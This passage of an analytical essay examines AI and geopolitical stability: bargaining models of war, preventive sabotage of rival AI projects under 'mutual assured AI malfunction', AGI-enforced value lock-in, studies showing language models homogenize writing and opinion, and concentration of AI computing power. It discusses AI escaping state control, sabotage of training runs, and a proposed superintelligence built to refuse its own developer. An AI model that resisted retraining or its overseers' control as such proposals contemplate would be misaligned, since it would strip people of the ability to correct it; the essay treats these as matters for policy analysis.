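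War breaks out in this model because the satisfied state has to guess how much to concede. Suppose the dissatisfied state has an 80 percent chance of winning and holds half the territory, and fighting would cost the satisfied state 0.6 of the territory's value. The satisfied state does best to offer a 60 percent share. The dissatisfied state will still attack if its own cost of fighting is below 0.2, which has a probability of 20 percent. If the satisfied state's cost is below 0.4, it does better to concede nothing and accept a 30 percent risk of war. Averaged over all the costs the satisfied state might have, the risk of war is 21 percent.

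These percentages depend on Powell's assumptions about costs, but the central result doesn't. As long as neither state enjoys taking risks, war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the distribution of power. Statistical studies have generally not accounted for the division of benefits, which may explain why they disagree about whether an equal distribution of power is safer. The model covers only two states, and the distribution of power between them never changes.

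The result implies that equalizing access to AI may not secure peace. A state that was weak when its neighbors settled borders, markets and voting rights may have received very little. If AI makes it as powerful as they are, the gap between its power and its benefits widens, and they will have to concede something or risk a war.

### Why a declining state might attack

States may also fight when they know everything about each other's strength and costs. Since war destroys part of what they are fighting over, there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. But *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large and rapid shift in power can prevent them from agreeing on it, because the rising state can't bind itself to respect the agreement later.

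Suppose two states share a prize that yields a benefit of 1 in each period, and either can fight for all of it. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize permanently, but the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on. Both states value a benefit in the next period at 90 percent of the same benefit now, which is a discount factor of 0.9. A benefit of 1 in every period is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and a state that would win with probability *p* values war at (*p* − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9).

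One state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but its chance will drop to 0.2 in the next period and stay there. War now is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4 to it. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize today, worth 1. From the next period on, its rival would win with probability 0.8 and so would value war at 0.7/0.1 = 7. The rival won't accept less than that, which leaves at most 3 of the 10 for the declining state. Because those benefits start a period later, they are worth at most 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, which is less than the 4 from war, so the declining state attacks.

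War gives each state 4, while a permanent equal division would give each 5. The rising state would willingly promise such a division today. But it could get 7 by fighting in the next period, and Powell observes that a state in that position is certain to want to break its promise. Its rival can foresee this and fights while it still has an even chance.

A slower shift gives the states time to make a deal that doesn't depend on trust. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in six steps of 0.05. During the shift, the rising state lets it have a share equal to its current chance of winning plus 0.45. The table compares this deal with war in several periods, counting all benefits from each period on.

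| Period | Declining state's chance of winning | Its share | Deal / war for the declining state | Deal / war for the rising state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 85% | 4 / 3 | 6 / 5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 75% | 3 / 2 | 7 / 6 |
| 7 and later | 0.20 | 20% | 2 / 1 | 8 / 7 |

When power shifts gradually, neither side ever does better by fighting, because the rising state compensates the declining state for its later losses by giving it generous shares along the way. If the shift is sudden, the rising state has only one period in which to do this, and even giving up the whole prize isn't enough.

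Higher losses from fighting would also keep the peace. If each side lost 0.12 rather than 0.1 by fighting, war would be worth 3.8 to the declining state and waiting could be worth up to 3.88. Nuclear war would cause far greater losses, so the argument for attacking before decline seldom applies to an all-out attack on a nuclear power. It applies better to an attack that would cause the attacker only small losses, such as secret sabotage of a data center.

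Economic growth rarely changes the balance of power fast enough to make major war more likely. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". AI could make them more common, especially now that its progress is speeding up. But a lead in AI will not change a state's chance of winning a war until the state has turned that lead into weapons, production or intelligence, and the time this takes may be the best protection against a sudden shift.

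The example also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. Destroying a rival's data centers would probably only delay the rival, since its researchers would still know how to build the system. The attacker would then have to strike again every few years or accept the shift it had tried to prevent, and both options make a first strike less attractive.

### Beliefs about AI and preventive attack

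A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that early in the nuclear age Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, so the prospect of losing the chance to stop a rival doesn't always lead to war.

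Whether AI could justify such an attack depends partly on whether it can defeat nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. He thinks that even AGI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or defend perfectly against its nuclear weapons. The attacker could not rehearse such a complex strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI but keeps its nuclear weapons is much safer than the worked example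 suggests.

But governments act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection. Suppose the declining state in the example thinks its chance of winning may either drop to 0.2 or stay at 0.5, and expects its share of the prize in each period to equal its chance of winning at that time. It will attack if it puts the probability of the drop above 37 percent. A government that puts it at 40 percent will therefore go to war, even if the rival's project would have come to nothing.

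RAND researchers studied this danger in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter also warns that advisers who tell leaders how much AI could change the world may give them a reason to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants imagined how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that whoever got it first would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants don't bear the consequences of their choices, but bypassing the usual procedures would remove chances to correct a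 mistaken belief.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have come. She therefore suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. The commitment problem is another reason to doubt Kreps's proposal, because transparency prevents wars that start from a misjudgment but won't reassure a state that correctly sees it is about to fall far behind. Powell makes a similar point about 1939, when Britain went to war after becoming more certain about what kind of adversary Hitler was. Speed makes the commitment problem worse because it leaves less time for the gradual concessions that kept the peace in the slower version of the example.

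### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of preventive attack can itself keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if any state seeks unilateral dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that knowing this will deter every state from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

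Rivals have reason to intervene because a state that controls a vastly superior AI could dominate them, and an AI that escapes the state's control threatens everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses. Spies first find out what the state's AI project is doing. Insiders or hackers may then secretly degrade the model's training or make chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, a rival can openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, first through hacking and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

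*Superintelligence Strategy* describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, as the default because large data centers are vulnerable. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, would raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. The paper argues that no treaty is needed as long as states understand the situation they are in.

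In the worked example, MAIM gives the rising state a reason to stop rising. If it continues, its rival attacks and each side gets 4. If it stops, the chance of winning stays at 0.5, and the two can divide the prize equally and get 5 each. But unless the rival can see that the rising state has stopped, it will still fear a sudden shift.

The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction (MAD) is misleading in one respect. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which both sides can usually recognize. MAIM requires them to threaten a country that has not attacked anyone, based on a judgment about where its research will lead. This could delay a decisive lead, but only by making the states that adopt MAIM ready to start a conflict.

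RAND's game-theoretic study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that the threat might be carried out. In its simplest model, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Both economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Repeating the choice can change this. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each side per round and mutual sabotage 1, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves it with 0. If each responds to sabotage with sabotage forever after, cooperation is in both sides' interest as long as they value the next round at more than a third of the present one. A race that may produce a permanent winner undermines this, because the loser may not get a chance to retaliate.

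### Detection, red lines and escalation

For MAIM to work, states must be able to detect a dangerous project in time. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, explain why this is harder than with nuclear weapons. Nuclear programs need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, and checking what a data center is doing could expose a country's economic and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can spy on most AI companies just by exploiting an unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging program. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies with an agreement.

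Espionage may well be easy against today's AI companies, but they will have good reason to improve their security once rivals threaten to sabotage them. AI inspectors remain speculative, and both governments would have to trust them. Even a company willing to be inspected may not want outsiders to see everything. Anthropic, for example, removed estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's report, and a rival government would want to know those estimates.

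Even fairly accurate detection is dangerous. Suppose that 2 of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag about 12 projects, of which fewer than two are real bids. Additional powers make the problem worse, because under MAIM any one of them can decide to attack. If each of a state's nine rivals has an independent 5 percent chance of mistakenly sabotaging its project in a given year, there is a 37 percent chance that at least one will do so.

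States also need to agree on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help, which they distinguish from research where AI only assists people. This distinction looked clearer in 2025 than it does now that AI-assisted research is speeding up Anthropic's progress. If people hand over their work one task at a time, there may be no point at which a rival can say the recursion has begun. A rival that attacks early will hit ordinary commercial research, but if it waits for certainty, it may be too late to stop the recursion.

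*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell destabilizing projects from data centers that merely serve consumers. Inspections would protect ordinary services, but the leading developers are harder to classify because they sell AI to the public and use the same systems to build better ones. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call setting the thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and needs constant adjustment.

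Sabotage could still escalate. A government whose data center loses power may not know who is responsible, and with nine rivals it could easily retaliate against the wrong one. Mueller notes that threats of punishment do little to deter attacks that nobody can trace. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation ladders clear in advance, rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also mention a joint off-switch. These measures would make an attack less deadly, though a state that expects few deaths may be more willing to attack.

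Their advice on secrecy is harder to reconcile with deterrence. They want every state to know that its rivals are ready to attack, but they also value cyberattacks that are hard to detect because training runs often go wrong on their own. A developer may mistake sabotage for a software bug, fix it and continue, or it may suspect sabotage behind every bug and retaliate for an attack that never took place.

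There are other ways to avert preventive attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Mueller's options include promising rewards, such as shared technology, and hardening or hiding AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. Hardening and hiding would undermine MAIM, which depends on every major project remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that states agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Under such an agreement, a government would have to leave its most valuable AI exposed to attack by its rivals and by anyone else.

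## Stability as a lasting plurality of values

Suppose the ten states keep their independence for a hundred years and fight no wars. Their citizens learn from similar AI tutors and consult similar AI advisers, and by the end they all live by the same creed. This world has persistence and peace, but someone who cares about plurality of values would say it has lost much of what made ten states better than one.

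One reason to mind everyone adopting the same creed is that it may be wrong. For most of history, people accepted practices such as slavery that nearly everyone now condemns, and they couldn't tell which of their convictions their descendants would reject. We are probably in the same position. As long as some people live by other values, they can point out what the majority has overlooked. Without them, a mistake may go unnoticed, and a long peace would only help it last. The other reason, which applies even if the creed is harmless, is that people want to live by their own traditions. A monastery or a secular commune that has to adopt the general way of life has lost something, even if nobody has attacked it.

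### How AI could make values last

Until now no creed has lasted forever, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could remove all these limits. He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in when people suddenly become much less uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could have adopted many different values before some point, but afterward all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

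This definition is broader than the one in MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*. According to Robin Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, lock-in in the book meant that the values controlling people's actions stop changing. Under the broader definition, a society can keep changing and still be locked in. For example, a ruling party might rewrite its economic policy every decade but never again allow an election.

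Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a government could use AGI to preserve its constitution. The government first trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds its military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases. Next, it stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Finally, it reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions haven't changed their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

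Leaders could also extend their own lives, or copy their minds and staff the government with the copies. They might not need to repress anyone, because if most future beings are AI systems, a regime that chooses their preferences can create a population that sincerely supports it.

A government that is initially secure for only ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether its rule lasts indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the government has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the government has an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

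The first step is the weak point, because engineers would have to align an AGI so well that it applies an old text sensibly to situations nobody foresaw. If they make a subtle mistake, reloading the original will restore it. MacAskill is not certain that lock-in will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to matter a great deal, since people in power have so often tried to entrench themselves with much poorer tools.

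### Numbers, power and revision

Whether a plurality of values has lasted depends on how many outlooks people hold, how much those outlooks can shape the way people live, and whether people can still revise them.

The number of outlooks is the easiest to observe. In the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, the forces of Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. A simple count can mislead, as it does with states. If 91 percent of people hold one outlook and nine other outlooks have 1 percent each, the count is ten but the effective number is only 1.2.

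People can keep their values but lose the ability to live by them. Under Elizabeth I, England still had many Catholics, but the Act of Uniformity outlawed their Mass and penalized people who stayed away from Anglican services. A future government could impose a milder version by letting citizens believe whatever they like while every school, hospital and court relies on one AI system with one set of rules. Citizens' beliefs may then change to match how they live. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

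People can also lose the ability to revise their values in a world where many outlooks survive, each governing its own society. MacAskill thinks military technology might come to favor defense so strongly that no state could ever conquer another. If ten such states each had an AGI enforcing its constitution, their ten ways of life would persist and no new one could emerge. Individuals might make their own values impossible to revise, too. MacAskill imagines a zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith.

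Which of these matters most depends on why one wants plurality. If the aim is to protect against error, revision matters most, because ten fixed outlooks may share the same mistake. All ten constitutions might permit factory farming, for example, which would be a mistake if animals matter morally. Someone who mainly wants communities to live by their own traditions will care more about power and may accept some limits on revision. A religious community that keeps its children away from outside AI tutors protects its way of life partly by making it harder for the children to question.

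### Truces and shared principles

People with conflicting outlooks need some arrangement for living together, and it may rest on convenience or on principle. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) calls an arrangement of convenience a modus vivendi. His example is a treaty that two states keep because neither would gain by breaking it. Each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if circumstances change.

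In an overlapping consensus, people support the same political principles for different moral reasons. Rawls imagines a society where some citizens have a religion whose account of faith leads to toleration, others follow a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and the rest think that political values like freedom and fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. His test for an overlapping consensus is whether each group would still support the principles if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test, because both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Any toleration between them would have lasted only until one side was strong enough to end it.

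Suppose two equally strong religious groups share one of the ten states. Each values mutual toleration at 60, a state that enforces its own faith at 100, and a state that enforces the other's faith at 0. A struggle for control subtracts 20 from each group's outcome, so a group that would win with probability *p* values the struggle at 100*p* − 20. At even odds that is 30, so both prefer toleration. Then members of one group gain control of the AI systems that run the police, which raises their chance of winning to 90 percent. They now value the struggle at 70, which is more than they value toleration, so toleration ends.

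If both faiths instead teach that forced worship is worthless, the followers of each might value a state that enforces their own faith at only 40. After the same shift in power, the struggle would be worth 0.9 × 40 − 20 = 16, far less than toleration. Even certain victory would be worth only 20. Rawls's believers would not calculate like this, since they think suppression is wrong whatever it brings them. But their toleration survives the shift for the same reason, which is that they don't want a state that enforces their faith, even if they have the power to create one.

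This matters for AI because AI may shift power quickly, both between states and within them. MacAskill suggests that AI could also preserve a modus vivendi. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AI will enforce a treaty. The treaty would then bind even a side that had become strong enough to break it. Each country would have to verify the other's systems, and both would depend on those systems working as intended.

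AI might also remove one of Rawls's reasons for expecting disagreement to last. He thought a free society will always contain conflicting outlooks, and that only oppressive state power could keep everyone loyal to one. That is plausible for people who grow up and think for themselves, but a government that could choose the next generation's preferences would not need oppression to keep them loyal to one outlook.

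The main objection to Rawls is that people may disagree too deeply for any overlapping consensus. Rawls accepts that such a consensus is often impossible until people change some of their firmest beliefs. He even doubts that utilitarians, who want to maximize total or average welfare, could reliably join, because they might find that suppressing some people's liberties increases it. He was also writing about citizens of one constitutional democracy, who share a political tradition, whereas the ten states may not.

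Ferrara's *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* describes the political philosopher John Gray as holding that the basic goods every worthwhile life needs, including rights, often conflict. If so, even people who agree on the list of goods may disagree on political principles. Ferrara replies that Rawls meant overlapping consensus as an ideal by which to judge societies, not as a description of existing ones. That answers the charge that Rawls was naive, but it doesn't help people whose neighbors share few of their principles.

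History gives some reason to hope that a truce between groups with different values can grow into a moral commitment. The Catholic Church formally endorsed religious freedom in 1965, four centuries after the wars of religion began. A truce had given people time to develop moral reasons for keeping it, which they could do only because they could still revise their doctrines. If sixteenth-century rulers had been able to make their creeds permanent, toleration between Catholics and Protestants would still depend on the balance of power.

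### Coexistence without agreement

Perhaps a diverse society doesn't need even Rawls's limited agreement on principles. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticize AI researchers for assuming that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one set of values. They call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and prefer to treat disagreement as permanent. Some cultures think a fair division is an equal one, while others go by need, effort or rank, and more education has not settled the disagreement. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare society to a patchwork quilt whose stitches are courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise.

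These institutions can work even when people disagree with their decisions. The losing side in a lawsuit may accept the ruling because it respects the court, fears the police, or benefits from the system overall, or simply out of habit. By Rawls's test, acceptance based on fear or self-interest would be only a modus vivendi. The form of plurality that Leibo and colleagues describe depends instead on spreading authority across enough centers of power that no group can dominate the rest.

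They recommend AI systems that know more about the setting they operate in, keep learning from feedback, and follow norms that each community can shape. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share the decisions. They argue that a single system that has to be acceptable in every setting will be bland in all of them, because its designers must suit the least forgiving one. A comedy writer and a technical support desk need an AI to behave in different ways, even if the same model could serve both.

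Some disagreements have ended, and most people are glad that they have, so it is hard to treat all disagreement as permanent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, lists slavery, civil rights, democracy and the treatment of women among the issues on which prevailing views have improved. If that is right, some convergence is moral progress, and a world that still held every view from 1800 would be worse than ours.

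Leibo and colleagues deny that their view means "anything goes". Pluralist societies can condemn war crimes, for instance, to protect coexistence. This reason applies to wrongs that provoke conflict, but a society can manage conflict and remain stable while it mistreats those who cannot fight back. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of chickens, which cannot organize or strike, and they worry that people may design digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

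Agreement is still weak evidence of truth. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, modern people approve of the trend toward liberal values partly because it shaped them. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, because trading nations had reason to conform, or because the countries that industrialized first happened to hold them. None of these causes would reliably lead to better values after AI has transformed the economy.

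Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that advanced AI will bring everyone to the same view. People who seem to agree today may just not have thought for very long. Two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. People who reflect with the help of different AI advisers could diverge in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. For example, someone who cares about litter might start recycling if a neighbor who cares about recycling stops littering, and both would think the world had improved. Such trade requires people who still disagree and still have something to offer each other.

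Whether convergence on shared values is moral progress or lock-in depends partly on how it happens. Little is lost when an outlook disappears because its holders changed their minds, particularly if later generations could revive it. The loss is more serious if a government suppresses the outlook, if competition eliminates it whatever its merits, or if people slowly forget it because their AI assistants never bring it up.

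### Evidence that AI narrows expression

Researchers have mostly studied that last possibility by examining what language models write. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means practically identical. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

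For comparison, responses to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison overstates the models' uniformity, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody had given the same requests to people, so we don't know whether people would have given more varied answers.

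Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known test in *Artificial Hivemind*, which asks for a metaphor about time. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Among responses that offered only one metaphor, the share was 85 percent and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, by a formula that gives rare answers more weight than squared shares do. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Users who ask for something different can evidently get it, which is encouraging, but many users won't ask, so Jiang and colleagues want developers to train models to be more varied by default.

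People who write with AI also come to write more like each other. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which using a language model made different authors' argumentative essays more alike. It also cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that AI made style more uniform but left the core content the same. Using different companies' models may not prevent this, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports research in which style converged anyway. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of researchers' native languages in their English abstracts have weakened since language models appeared. The traces weakened further when a model rewrote the abstracts, although few researchers let a model rewrite everything.

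### Evidence that AI narrows opinion

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes a way in which AI could narrow what people believe. Developers train a model on what users say, and the users then take the model's answers as independent evidence. The answers repeat the users' own opinions, so users in effect count those opinions twice and become more confident. The next model is then trained on what these more confident users say.

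In their mathematical version, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ relative to its own, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the truth, but above 1 the group becomes ever more certain of a false answer. With 100 people, raising both weights from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the product from 0.81 to 1.21, which is enough to lock in an error.

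This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for an AI with a billion users, but only if the weight the AI gives each user doesn't fall as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also assumes that people never talk to each other and that the question has a true answer, which is disputed for questions about values.

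Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in 837,989 conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts in users' messages that concerned morality, politics or religion and measured how varied these were. Over about a year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each time a new version of a model replaced the old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Other events at the same dates could also have changed what people asked about. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, which seems right.

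Simulations give clearer results but use AI agents in place of people. Qiu and colleagues had 100 agents with different opinions on a political or social question repeatedly consult an AI authority that knew all their opinions. On each of four questions, the agents ended up close together near one extreme. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), groups of agents that communicated with each other also became more extreme, and in 53 runs every agent that took a position ended on the same side. Prompts meant to preserve disagreement mostly delayed its loss by about one round. By contrast, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that an AI instructed to be neutral pulled simulated groups away from extremes and toward a balanced view. Plurality is also lost, however, if everyone comes to hold the same moderate opinion.

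Giving each person a different AI is one possible remedy. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how writers adapt to an assistant and finds conditions under which personal assistants preserve differences that a shared one would erase. Qiu and colleagues are skeptical, because an assistant that adapts to one user may simply repeat that user's beliefs back. Personalization could thus preserve many outlooks while making each harder to revise.

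None of these studies measures values directly. Two people who both compare time to a river may disagree about abortion, God and animal rights, and a model could express one moral outlook in many styles. Users also don't adopt everything they read. But because models give similar outputs, people who consult several of them may be getting fewer independent opinions than they think. The outputs also show what people will see if they accept the first answer, which could matter a good deal over decades if children learn from the same few systems.

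Researchers could learn more by giving models moral dilemmas and inferring their values from the choices they make, as *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) does with everyday problems. To study people's values rather than models', Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, so that researchers can see whose beliefs change. Even a large, long experiment of this kind would measure only what people believe, and not whether they can live by those beliefs, which also depends on who runs the schools, courts and AI systems around them.

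## States and firms as the centers of power

Only states count as actors in the ten-state world. Suppose five companies in one of those states build the world's best AI and its government builds none. The government could send police to the companies' offices, but it couldn't build the next model itself. To count the centers of power in that country, we need a test that works for companies as well as states.

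### A test for counting an actor

An actor counts as a center of power if it can act without permission, survive another's hostility and replace what others supply. The first two conditions are already part of the definition. The third matters because a supplier that can cut an actor off can also demand a say in what that actor does.

No state or firm can replace all of its suppliers, so if centers of power had to be completely self-sufficient, there would be none. The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, but Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China provides more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers and has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors.

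A useful way to judge an actor's dependence on a supplier is to ask how long it could carry on without that supplier and whether it could hurt the supplier in return. A country that loses its source of chips still has the chips it has already bought, while a country that rents AI over the internet can lose access the same day.

It also matters where an activity takes place and who owns it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while four take place on Vietnam's territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection alone gives a government control. Vietnam could seize a foreign-owned factory without gaining the designs or machines that make it useful, and Switzerland can regulate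 a company's head office but not its plants abroad.

### The case for states

States have territory and the power to make law, and unlike AI companies, they have armies. A large data center can't be moved, and it needs permits and a connection to the power grid, so the local government can inspect it, tax it, shut it down or take it over. Companies also depend on courts to enforce their ownership of their models.

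In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world bipolar, dominated by the United States and China. In 2024, the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to make the AI world multipolar by excelling at some part of the technology, such as chips or energy. Segal suspects that this hope may be unrealistic. If leading models continue to need enormous amounts of energy, computing and capital, and if AI begins to speed up its own development, the middle powers may never catch up.

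*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting choice as one between dependency and weakness. A state that relies on American or Chinese AI risks data theft and loss of service. A state that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. Under the test, the dependent state needs another actor's permission, and the weak state may not survive another actor's hostility.

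An essay from the research organization Forethought describes a more extreme outcome. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence in American data centers, after which the United States might produce, say, 99 percent of the world's output. By that measure, the effective number of economies would be 1/0.99², or about 1.02. Middle powers would be "left in the dust" by default. For now they have some leverage, because the United States needs their help, including their chips, to stay ahead of China.

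The essay suggests several ways to use this leverage. Middle powers could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, or demand a way to disable American data centers if the United States breaks its promises. Those with nuclear weapons could make sure enough of their arsenal would survive a first strike. Eventually, middle powers could insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States crush them.

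This is meant to solve the commitment problem between a rising state and its neighbors. The promise would be fully binding only if the United States could not retrain, replace or destroy the AI that enforces it. The essay acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. The middle powers, like any lagging state, would also have to press their demand while they still have leverage.

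The 99 percent figure is an illustration, and the essay gives a reason the outcome could be less lopsided. To be useful, AI has to work with factories, skilled people and established businesses, most of which are outside the United States. If competition keeps the price of AI low, much of the gain may go to those skilled people and to the owners of the factories and businesses.

### How many AI powers there are

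Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, the Chinese share at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. The squared shares add up to 0.5875, which gives an effective number of 1.7. So although many states have some AI, computing power is more concentrated than if two states had half each. The effective number would still be 1.7 if one country held all of the remaining 5 percent.

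The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters as of May 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth has continued, capacity is now more than six times what it was in May 2025, and most of it was added after the estimate.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a more recent estimate, from October 2026. Based on customs records, it finds that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The effective number is between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how the remaining 18 percent is divided. The small increase from the earlier estimate doesn't show that power has spread, because the methods differ.

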